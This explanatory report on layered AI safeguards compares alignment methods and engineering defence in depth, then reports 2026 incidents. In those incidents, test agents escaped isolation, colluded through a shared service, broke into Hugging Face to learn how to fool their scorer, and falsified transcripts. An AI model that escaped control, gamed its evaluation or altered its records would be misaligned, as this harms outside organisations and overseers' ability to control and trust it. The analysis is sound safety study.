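| Condition | Methods it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
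| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap, and they share five of the seven failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training also have a sixth, collusion. On this analysis, a developer who uses all three still has no method that avoids any of the shared five. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three methods adjust a model that has already learned its abilities in pre-training and depend on someone judging its outputs correctly.

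Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Dangerous generalisation is the only problem that neither guards against, though it is unclear how much debate would cost. Nobody has yet built debate into the training of a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also avoid most of the shared weaknesses, but competing companies are unlikely to accept their cost. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue both methods.

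The comparison is a careful judgement, not a measurement, as Dung and Mai themselves stress, and parts of it are inconsistent. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text, AI systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. This inconsistency appears in both the preprint and the published version. It affects one of the paper's recommendations, which counts iterated amplification among the two methods with the fewest failure modes. The method has two failure modes according to the table but four according to the text, which is more than representation engineering has. Dung and Mai are also more pessimistic in the text than in the table about whether Scientist AI would remain safe at very high capability.

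The result for the three cheap methods doesn't depend on these entries. But it doesn't show that cheap methods in general share weaknesses, because the table also lists representation engineering as cheap, with only two failure modes.

Even a perfectly accurate table of this kind couldn't give a probability of failure. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it shows which situations are hard for which layers, but not how hard they are or how often they arise. If two methods each fail 20% of the time under some condition, using both still adds considerable protection there, but it adds little if each fails 95% of the time. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, access controls and other measures outside training, which they consider promising for defence in depth because they differ from the methods in the table. A developer's full set of layers may therefore be more diverse than the table suggests.

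### What makes layers more independent

Layers have less in common when they work on different principles. According to Ghanem, AI systems that build and check software may share training data, ancestry (one model may descend from another), training procedure, tools and instructions, among other things. Replacing a monitor with another company's model changes some of these, but the two companies probably trained on much of the same public text. A study Ghanem cites, of about 331,000 programs from nine models, found that the models made broadly the same coding errors. Using models from different suppliers is therefore only weak evidence that the layers are independent.

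Controls that don't rely on judgment give more protection. A permission system doesn't assess whether the measurement data look like rubbish, so it can't repeat the agent's mistake about them. In 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The company recovered its data from a snapshot that the platform had stored. Unlike the instruction, the snapshot didn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so it still worked when the instruction failed. Afterwards the platform separated development from live data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

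Such controls are independent of the model but cover only what someone has specified. A program that checks for memory errors won't detect that a user can read another user's records. Mathematical proofs have the same limit. If every layer checks against the same specification, an error in that specification gets past all of them. Many of the joint failures in the missile program came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so it makes sense for someone other than its author to review the specification.

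Human reviewers can provide an independent check, but they tend to trust a usually reliable system too much and to adopt the monitor's verdict if they read it first. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that managers occasionally plant faults to keep reviewers alert. For the folder agent, the administrator would read the proposed command and decide whether to approve it before learning that the monitor had rated it safe.

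These measures take money and time. Two models from different suppliers are harder to maintain than one, and independent human judgement is slow. Ghanem would let agents act without step-by-step approval when people can quickly reverse the action or a reliable independent check exists, and would reserve people's attention for the rest. The company's administrator would then approve changes to the permissions or the backups, which the other layers depend on, and leave routine file operations to the automatic controls.

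### Measuring independence

The simplest measurement compares how often layers fail together with how often they would if they were independent. Ghanem defines a ratio for a system that makes mistakes and a checker that should catch them:

ρ = (rate of mistakes that get past the checker) / (rate of mistakes × checker's miss rate on planted mistakes).

The planted mistakes have to come from somewhere other than the system itself. If ρ is 1, the system's mistakes and the checker's misses are independent. A higher value means the checker is especially bad at catching this system's mistakes, and a lower value means it is especially good at catching them.

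Suppose the folder agent attempts something destructive in 2% of its tasks, and the monitor misses 10% of the destructive commands that testers plant. If the two failures were independent, 0.2% of tasks would end in undetected damage. If the true figure is 0.8%, ρ is 4, and the monitor is missing 40% of the agent's own destructive commands, four times the rate measured with planted ones.

One overall figure can hide differences between types of fault, because a monitor's failures may be independent of an agent's on deleted files but closely correlated with them on leaked data. Ghanem therefore wants a separate ratio for each type of fault, and a new measurement whenever either model changes. The faults in the test should also stay secret and change regularly, so nobody can tune a system to them. The article reports no experiments, and Ghanem says nobody has directly tested whether AI systems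 fail together when they fill all three roles of building, defending and testing software.

Measuring independence takes more testing when failures are rare. Suppose an agent errs in one task in 100, and a developer wants to show that an error gets past the monitor in no more than one task in 10,000. The monitor then has to catch at least 99% of the errors. By the 3/*n* rule, it must catch about 300 errors in a row to support that figure, and collecting 300 natural errors takes about 30,000 tasks. Testing the agent and monitor together as a single system would take just as many. Testers can save time by provoking errors deliberately, but those errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

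Tests with provoked or planted errors also can't show whether two layers that fail on different known faults would both fail on a fault nobody has imagined. Developers can get closer to an answer by testing both layers on faults discovered after the layers were built, since neither design could have accounted for them.

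## Layered protection in other engineering fields, and how AI systems differ

Engineers who build reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have spent decades trying to stop their layers of protection from failing together. AI developers cite these industries as precedents. But the engineers' methods rely on conditions that AI systems may not meet, and the layers have sometimes failed badly even in those industries.

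### Five levels in nuclear power

The standard account of layered protection is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It describes five levels of protection, each meant to take over if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent disturbances and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
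| 2 | Detect failures and return the plant to normal | Control systems and surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling, accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit severe accidents that go beyond the plan | Extra equipment, improvised action by trained staff |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

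The first four levels mainly protect a series of physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the walls of the cooling circuit and the containment building.

Designers build level 3 around a list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, each of which stands for a group of similar ones. Designers of early plants planned only for these accidents. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, engineers also planned for events that weren't on the list. One result was a new kind of emergency procedure that can work even in an accident nobody predicted, because operators respond to symptoms, such as a falling water level, without first working out which accident is happening.

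The safety systems follow rules of redundancy, diversity and separation. Redundancy means installing more equipment than the job needs, for example four pumps where two would do. It protects against random breakdowns, but a flaw in the pumps' design could still stop all four. Diversity deals with that by adding equipment that works differently, such as a pump driven by steam instead of electricity. Separation puts distance or thick walls between the units so that one fire can't reach them all.

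The IAEA's advisers call the independence of the levels a key element of the method, but they accept that engineers can't always achieve it. If the steel vessel around the reactor core burst suddenly, the later levels might not be enough. Engineers therefore choose the steel carefully, add wide safety margins and inspect the vessel periodically. The advisers also say that having several layers doesn't justify running a plant while one of them is missing.

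### Layer-of-protection analysis in chemical plants

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident will happen despite the layers. They take one cause of one accident, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by each layer's chance of failing when needed. They expect the answer to be right only to within a factor of about ten, so they use round numbers. Most of the numbers below come from the LOPA textbook that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published in 2001. The figure for alarms comes from the final edition of *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005 and caused a huge explosion.

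| Layer | Credited chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 1 in 10 |
| Operator responding to an alarm from that system | 1 in 10 at best |
| Pressure relief valve | 1 in 100 |
| Rupture disc, which bursts to release pressure | 1 in 100 |

Engineers can count a layer as reducing risk only if it meets several conditions. It must not share a part with whatever caused the problem or with another layer. It must also be able to stop the particular harm in time. A wall around a petrol tank, for instance, keeps spilled fuel out of the groundwater but does not stop a vapour cloud from exploding. Finally, the company must maintain the layer well enough to achieve the risk reduction claimed for it, and keep records that an auditor can check.

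An earlier edition of the guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2007), imagines a depot that fills a petrol tank once a week. An operator who hears the alarm needs up to 30 minutes to stop the flow, and the tank overflows 40 minutes after the alarm sounds, so the alarm can count as a layer. Suppose the depot also has an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve, which fails one time in 100. Suppose too that an operator miscalculates the free space in the tank about once every two years, and that the tank's level gauge sticks once every ten years. (These failure rates are invented.)

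For the operator's mistake, both layers count:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 overflows a year.

For the stuck gauge, the result depends on where the alarm gets its signal. If it reads from the same gauge, it will stay silent, and LOPA gives it no credit:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year.

The rarer cause therefore leads to twice as many overflows as the other, and the depot should expect an overflow from either cause about once in 670 years. An analyst who counted on the alarm in both cases would have calculated once in about 1,700 years. The depot can reduce the rate to that level by giving the alarm its own sensor.

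Two of the method's originators still find companies breaking its rules. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, complain that analysts pick failure rates from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them. Some analysts count a system with two sensors, two valves and one controller as two independent systems, although both depend on the controller. Others count two people from the same shift as separate layers.

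Several companies found that their relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. However, 1% to 4% of the time, staff had left an isolation valve next to the relief valve closed, although it was tagged as open, which made the relief valve useless. The committee behind a later textbook therefore decided to assume that such an arrangement fails 1 in 10 times when needed, until audits or better equipment justify a lower figure. Similarly, an AI monitor might perform very well in tests but give no protection because someone has switched it off.

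### Duplicate and dissimilar systems in aircraft

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air for repairs, so designers duplicate whatever keeps it flying. Where one design fault could disable every copy, they also use dissimilar systems, which do the same job in different ways. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has five main computers for its elevators and wing controls. The computers are of two types, which use different processors and run software written by different teams. Inside each computer, one channel issues commands and another checks them. If all five computers fail, the pilots still have rough control of the aircraft through mechanical links to the tail.

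The missile-program experiments suggest that separate teams still make some of the same programming mistakes, so the mechanical links probably add more independence than the second type of computer does.

Redundant systems failed together on a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989 because they were too close to each other. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, any one of which could move its control surfaces well enough to fly. All three had pipes in the tail, near an engine. When that engine burst, fragments cut the pipes and the fluid drained from every system. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible. They reached an airport at Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, but the aircraft crashed on landing, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The manufacturer later added a shut-off valve to keep fluid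 in part of one system after such damage.

### One flood at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over defences meant for waves of under 6 metres. It flooded most of the generators, the switchboards that distributed their power and, in some reactors, the batteries that ran the instruments. That single flood disabled the main cooling, the backup and much of what the staff needed to manage the accident. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

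One generator kept running and saved reactors 5 and 6. It used air for cooling instead of seawater, and it stood on higher ground. Two other air-cooled generators also survived, but they couldn't deliver power because their switchboards were under water.

The IAEA's advisers had warned in 1996 that a flood could cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. So engineers knew about this kind of failure, but the plant's defences assumed too small a wave. The IAEA (2016) says it revised its design requirements to take account of the accident. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists the lessons behind the revision: plants need wider margins against natural hazards, more independence between levels of protection, and designs that avoid "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions cause a sudden collapse.

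Nuclear engineers kept using layered protection, which they call defence in depth, after the Fukushima accident. In *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) concluded that the accident had confirmed the concept's merits, though they worked for EDF, which runs France's reactors. The IAEA's advisers agree that the concept is still valid. But in *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), they say that plants need stronger independence, redundancy and diversity at every level, almost 30 years after they first set out those rules in detail.

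### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but the function read only one at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 346 people died in the crashes.

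The aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe didn't prevent the accidents, because Boeing had rated a fault in this function as less than catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it, which made them a layer of protection, but it hadn't told them how the function worked. In LOPA's terms, Boeing credited the pilots' response without checking that they could carry it out.

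*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) blames business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that the function had already worked well on a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Regulators grounded the aircraft for well over a year. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, stay off if they disagree, and act only once each time it is triggered. Pilots also received new training.

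### Four safety mechanisms at Goldsboro

In January 1961, a US B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective, so only the fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented it from detonating.

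If the four mechanisms had been independent and each had failed one time in 100, exactly three would fail in only about four accidents in a million, so it's far more likely that they weren't independent. The break-up put the bomb through much of what it would experience in a deliberate drop, when the mechanisms were meant to release. The remaining switch held and the bomb didn't explode, but one success is little evidence of how often the switch would hold in other crashes.

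### The Swiss cheese model and its critics

The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the controls. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor maintenance or a tight budget, which can go unnoticed for years. The picture has become popular in AI safety. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that explains how several layers can make up for the flaws in each.

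Critics object that accidents can happen without holes in the layers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that unexpected combinations of events are bound to cause some accidents in complex, tightly connected systems, and he therefore called such accidents "normal". Nancy Leveson goes further and argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs most likely jolted their sensors when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew could happen. The software registered the signal as a landing, as its specification allowed, and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

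Something similar could happen in the shared folder. Suppose the agent needs disk space and moves the measurement files to a temporary folder, which its permissions allow. The nightly backup skips temporary folders, so it replaces the previous copy of the project folder with one that lacks those files. Later that night, a cleaning script empties the temporary folder. Two years of data are lost even though the permissions, the backup and the script all worked as designed. Testing each of them separately would have found nothing wrong, so someone would have had to trace a file through all three to find the problem.

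Kroll and colleagues apply this criticism to AI. They think developers treat safety as a property of components when they train a model, run benchmarks on it or add a filter. They also dismiss the Swiss cheese model as an older idea in which failures are random. That is a little unfair to Reason, whose model allows a latent condition such as a tight budget to open holes in several slices at once, but it's fair to the model as people usually draw it. Kroll and colleagues would give safety staff senior positions, reward people who look for problems, and design systems so that the hazard never arises. For the folder agent, that could mean letting it work only on a copy of the data.

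However, they reject the question of whether AI itself could cause a disaster, so their account barely covers an agent that keeps trying until it finds a way around its controls.

### Whether anyone can list the hazards

The older methods start from a list of what can go wrong. In *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), the IAEA describes how assessors list what could challenge each of a plant's safety functions and how each challenge could arise. The task is manageable because a reactor has only three basic safety functions: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. Even so, experienced engineers miss things. Before the Buncefield explosion, the fuel industry didn't consider an explosion of that type likely at a storage depot.

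General-purpose AI is much harder to cover. Touzet and colleagues found that published risk scenarios tend to deal with one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. Ee and colleagues point out that nobody can fully identify the uses of a system that people can adapt to almost anything. So this condition doesn't hold for a general model released to the public.

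The comparison with other engineering fields holds better for one agent doing one job. Like reactor designers, the company with the shared folder can list what it needs to protect: the data, the privacy of that data and its own control of the permissions.

### Whether the parts behave the same from day to day

Engineers using LOPA can assign a relief valve a failure rate because similar valves have a long record and the valve behaves much the same on the test bench as on the tank. But the record applies only under similar conditions. Bridges and colleagues warn that a valve in clean gas has a very different reliability from one in acid.

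Current models don't meet this condition, since developers keep updating them and users keep giving them new kinds of work. Unlike valves, models have also learned, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to distinguish tests from real use.

The parts around a model can be much more stable than the model itself. A permission system that blocked a change yesterday will normally block the same change today, so a company can test it and keep records, as LOPA requires. This is a good reason to rely more on such parts than on the model's training.

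### Whether the layers are physically separate

Nuclear plants separate their safety systems with concrete walls and distance. An AI developer's layers of protection are mostly software, which can easily share a server, an administrator or a model. There is no separation when one large model does the work, checks its own actions and records them.

The IAEA's advisers raise the same concern about new reactor designs. They warn that small modular reactors might be more prone to common-cause failure, partly because several may stand on one site and share a control room or a cooling pool. They don't conclude that the designs are unsafe, but they say that such a plant must withstand shared causes of failure especially well if its safety case is based on only one reactor failing at a time.

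Software layers outside the model can also be separate if the developer pays for it. For example, a company can keep its backups on another machine, in another building, under an administrator whose account the agent can't reach. There is little public evidence of how consistently developers separate these layers.

Training resembles the reactor vessel because, if the AI system is capable enough, the other layers may not be able to make up for a failure in it. Engineers trust the vessel because they understand steel and can inspect it for cracks, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights with comparable confidence.

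### Whether anything is looking for a way through

The figures in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) are meaningful because the demands on a relief valve come from breakdowns and mistakes, not from someone trying one valve after another to find a weak one. Floods, similarly, are not directed at the lowest sea wall. Sabotage is an exception, which nuclear plants handle through guards and security planning.

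The condition clearly fails for misuse of AI. People deliberately attack leading models' safeguards and share what works. As described earlier, layers that had stopped known attacks did much worse against attacks designed to defeat all of them together. Even layers that let through one harmful request in 1,000 are likely to fail against someone who makes 1,000 attempts and learns from each one.

The evidence is more mixed on whether agents search for ways around their controls when no attacker is involved. In the office-task experiment, some models took forbidden shortcuts when the official procedure was impossible, and others never did. But agents are getting better at this kind of search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. An agent with that skill won't necessarily use it against its own controls, but developers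 can no longer assume it can't.

### Whether the harm has a limit

A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, and the IAEA's advisers match the number and strength of its defences to that amount. The worst accident can still be terrible, as Chernobyl was, but planners can map the areas they might have to evacuate. Most reactor accidents also develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restart failed equipment.

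An agent confined to one company's folder meets this condition because the company knows what is in the folder and what harm losing it would cause. A highly capable model with wide access may not meet it, because the harm it could do depends on what people connect it to and on abilities they may discover only later. Agents can also act faster than people can diagnose a problem. If the model has open weights, its misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, IISD's summary of the 2026 report.

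People disagree about whether the worst case includes human extinction, and no experiment can settle the question in advance. That uncertainty is enough to set AI apart from other industries. Unlike reactor designers, AI developers can't say how much their last barrier has to contain, because nobody has established an upper limit on the harm.

### Whether outsiders check the work

Nuclear plants need a licence, large fuel depots in Britain answer to a safety authority, and an aircraft type can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. This oversight doesn't always work. US regulators certified the 737 MAX after Boeing gave them incomplete information, but they also had the power to ground the whole model.

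AI developers face much less of this. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, another summary of the 2026 report, says that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law. Developers often keep key information to themselves, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that economic incentives discourage them from sharing it. OpenAI's agreement to let in six outside evaluators, described earlier, is a step towards independent checking, but evaluators who are there by agreement can't order a system out of use. Unlike the other conditions, this one doesn't depend on how AI works, so governments could meet it with existing technology.

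### Whether computer security is the closer comparison

Computer security also uses layers, and it defends against intelligent opponents. Ee and colleagues consider it an especially rich model for AI and borrow three of its methods for finding gaps in protection. A developer can list the safety activities an organisation needs, go through each stage of a model's life, or study the techniques attackers are known to use. Ee and colleagues would begin with the list of activities, since it can protect against threats nobody has identified yet. When they wrote in 2023, security teams already had a US government catalogue of about 1,000 controls, but AI developers had no equivalent.

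Computer security offers a close comparison with AI safety. Security teams now commonly assume that an intruder will get past some layers of protection, so they limit what each account can reach and watch for unusual behaviour inside the network. They also worry about insiders, who already have legitimate access. An AI agent is a kind of insider, and Google DeepMind's plan to treat its models like untrusted employees follows the same logic.

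AI developers have one advantage over security teams, who can't practise against an exact copy of a future attacker. Developers can run the same model thousands of times in isolation, change the information it is given and read its reasoning. They lose some of this advantage if the model can detect that it is being tested.

But computer security has never matched aviation's low failure rates. Companies often suffer breaches and rely on being able to recover, which most can. The industries with very low accident rates mostly deal with hazards that, unlike attackers, don't search for a way through. Security is probably the best guide available for harm that people can undo, but neither comparison gives much reassurance about large-scale, irreversible harm.

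### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, concludes that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection and limits the damage when any one safeguard fails.

The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, keeps that view but expects less of the developers' own layers. According to IISD, it finds that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. The report also warns that safeguards aren't keeping pace with capabilities. It concludes that layered safeguards will be necessary together with what it calls societal resilience, which includes stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. These measures correspond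 roughly to the nuclear industry's fifth level, since they reduce the harm after the developer's layers have failed. But unlike an evacuation plan, which is for a particular plant and kind of release, societal resilience has to cover harms that nobody has fully described.

Both judgements support using several layers instead of one, which hardly anyone disputes. Neither gives a probability that the layers will hold or shows whether several are enough.

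### What AI developers can still adapt

The older methods are still useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly about international politics and governance. Hatz answers the common criticism that the two fields are too different by arguing that learning why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself useful. Similarly, checking where an engineering method fails for AI shows a developer which layers of protection deserve the least trust.

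Suppose the folder agent attempts something destructive ten times a year. The company claims that its monitor catches nine attempts in ten and that the backup restores the data nine times in ten when the monitor fails, so it expects one loss every ten years. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, an analyst applying LOPA's rules strictly would give the monitor no credit, because it shares the model that failed, and would expect one loss a year. That estimate is probably too high, since the monitor would catch some of the attempts, but the company would have to show how many before counting on it.

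Bridges and colleagues insist that LOPA can't be used unless the layers are independent, which rules it out for many sets of AI safeguards. They recommend fault trees instead, which are diagrams that trace an accident back through every combination of failures that could cause it. A shared cause appears as one event that disables several layers. Touzet and colleagues explain how to adapt fault trees and similar tools to AI, and credit this kind of modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Fault trees include only the failures someone has thought of, so they help more with shared causes than with unanticipated behaviour.

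Recording near misses could help developers find behaviour that nobody anticipated. Bridges and colleagues count an event as a near miss if only the last one or two layers of protection prevented an accident, or if someone finds a layer that wasn't working. They think companies should record 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but the chemical industry records about two. AI developers could collect these records more easily than chemical plants can, because their systems log nearly everything an agent does. A destructive command that only the permission system stopped would count as a near miss, and so would a week in which the monitor was switched off but no accident occurred.

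## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about layered controls

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't expected the agents to work together, so the attack shows how real layers of protection perform when AI systems behave in unanticipated ways. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the barriers, alarms and repairs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

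### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released publicly.

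OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The office-task experiment described earlier had a similar result on a small scale, with far more shortcuts when the official procedure couldn't work.

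The agents were supposed to work alone, but on July 8 one began leaving messages for others on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success but give the others useful information.

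Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden texts without exploiting the flaws. But they expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, though OpenAI's version of the test apparently had no such check. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions online. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

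The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

### Which barriers and alarms failed

| Layer | What happened | What OpenAI changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of each agent's computer | Failed on July 9 | Requires stronger virtual machines for high-risk work |
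| Block on internet access | Stopped a direct attempt, then failed through the package service | Uses two separate layers of network controls |
| Separation between agents | Failed through the same service | Isolates, restricts or replaces shared services |
| Security alerts | Flagged the test on June 27, but staff let it continue | Is setting rules on who responds and when to stop |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Mostly covered internal coding work, not research | Covers training and testing of frontier models too |
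| Filters on dangerous requests | Off for the test | Remain off in such tests, so isolation matters more |

The package service was a common cause of failure. Agents had to reach it to do their work, and it could reach the internet on their behalf. Once they could misuse it, they could communicate with each other and reach the internet themselves. OpenAI nominally had several barriers, but two of the most important depended on this service being secure. An analyst applying the chemical industry's rules for layer of protection analysis (LOPA) wouldn't have counted those two as independent.

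OpenAI also had several warnings. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitor flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents taking the same test, which were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was a near miss, in the terms Bridges and colleagues use for chemical plants, and OpenAI had recorded it two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

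The service broke down under the agents' activity on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline. They repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7, although the incident response leaders still didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

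OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it has since expanded would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That's plausible, because the agents discussed cheating very openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

The agents also tampered with records of their actions, mostly to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. However, OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they refer to the same logs. The false entries in the transcripts were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' preparations for them remained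 visible. Still, a monitor that checks only recorded actions would rely on a record that some agents had learned to alter.

### What stopped the attack

Hugging Face's detection system, which uses language models to separate serious signals from routine ones, flagged the intrusion, and the company stopped the attack by cutting off the agents' access on July 13. By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 of its production machines, obtained passwords and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the passwords, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

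The attack was probably fading by the time Hugging Face ended it. The runs of many agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. The remaining agents had learned little about the scorer.

OpenAI's controls did not help stop the Hugging Face intrusion. The company investigated only after an alert on July 19, when agents were attacking its own systems. It linked the agents to the intrusion the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended.

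Some layers of control limited the damage, though they didn't prevent the attack. Hugging Face's permissions stopped agents running on GPT-5.6 from reaching a wider set of secrets. Other agents took over a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, but Modal says they did not break through its own isolation. Agents also planted altered software in OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI found no sign that any other job had run it.

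In this incident, safety filters hindered only the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked logs full of attack commands, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for the attacking agents.

### Other agents, other organisations

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures give agents fewer chances to escape, but they don't show whether the next agent that gets a chance would take it.

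CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported in August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the actions took place on the live internet. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate for this kind of test was probably between 4% and 15%. That is far too high for a system that runs thousands of times a day, but the tests don't measure the rate in ordinary use.

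In September, Australia was investigating an OpenAI agent that had opened non-public files and written other files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Agents that seek information to finish a task can evidently reach systems unrelated to AI testing.

### Whether the repairs held

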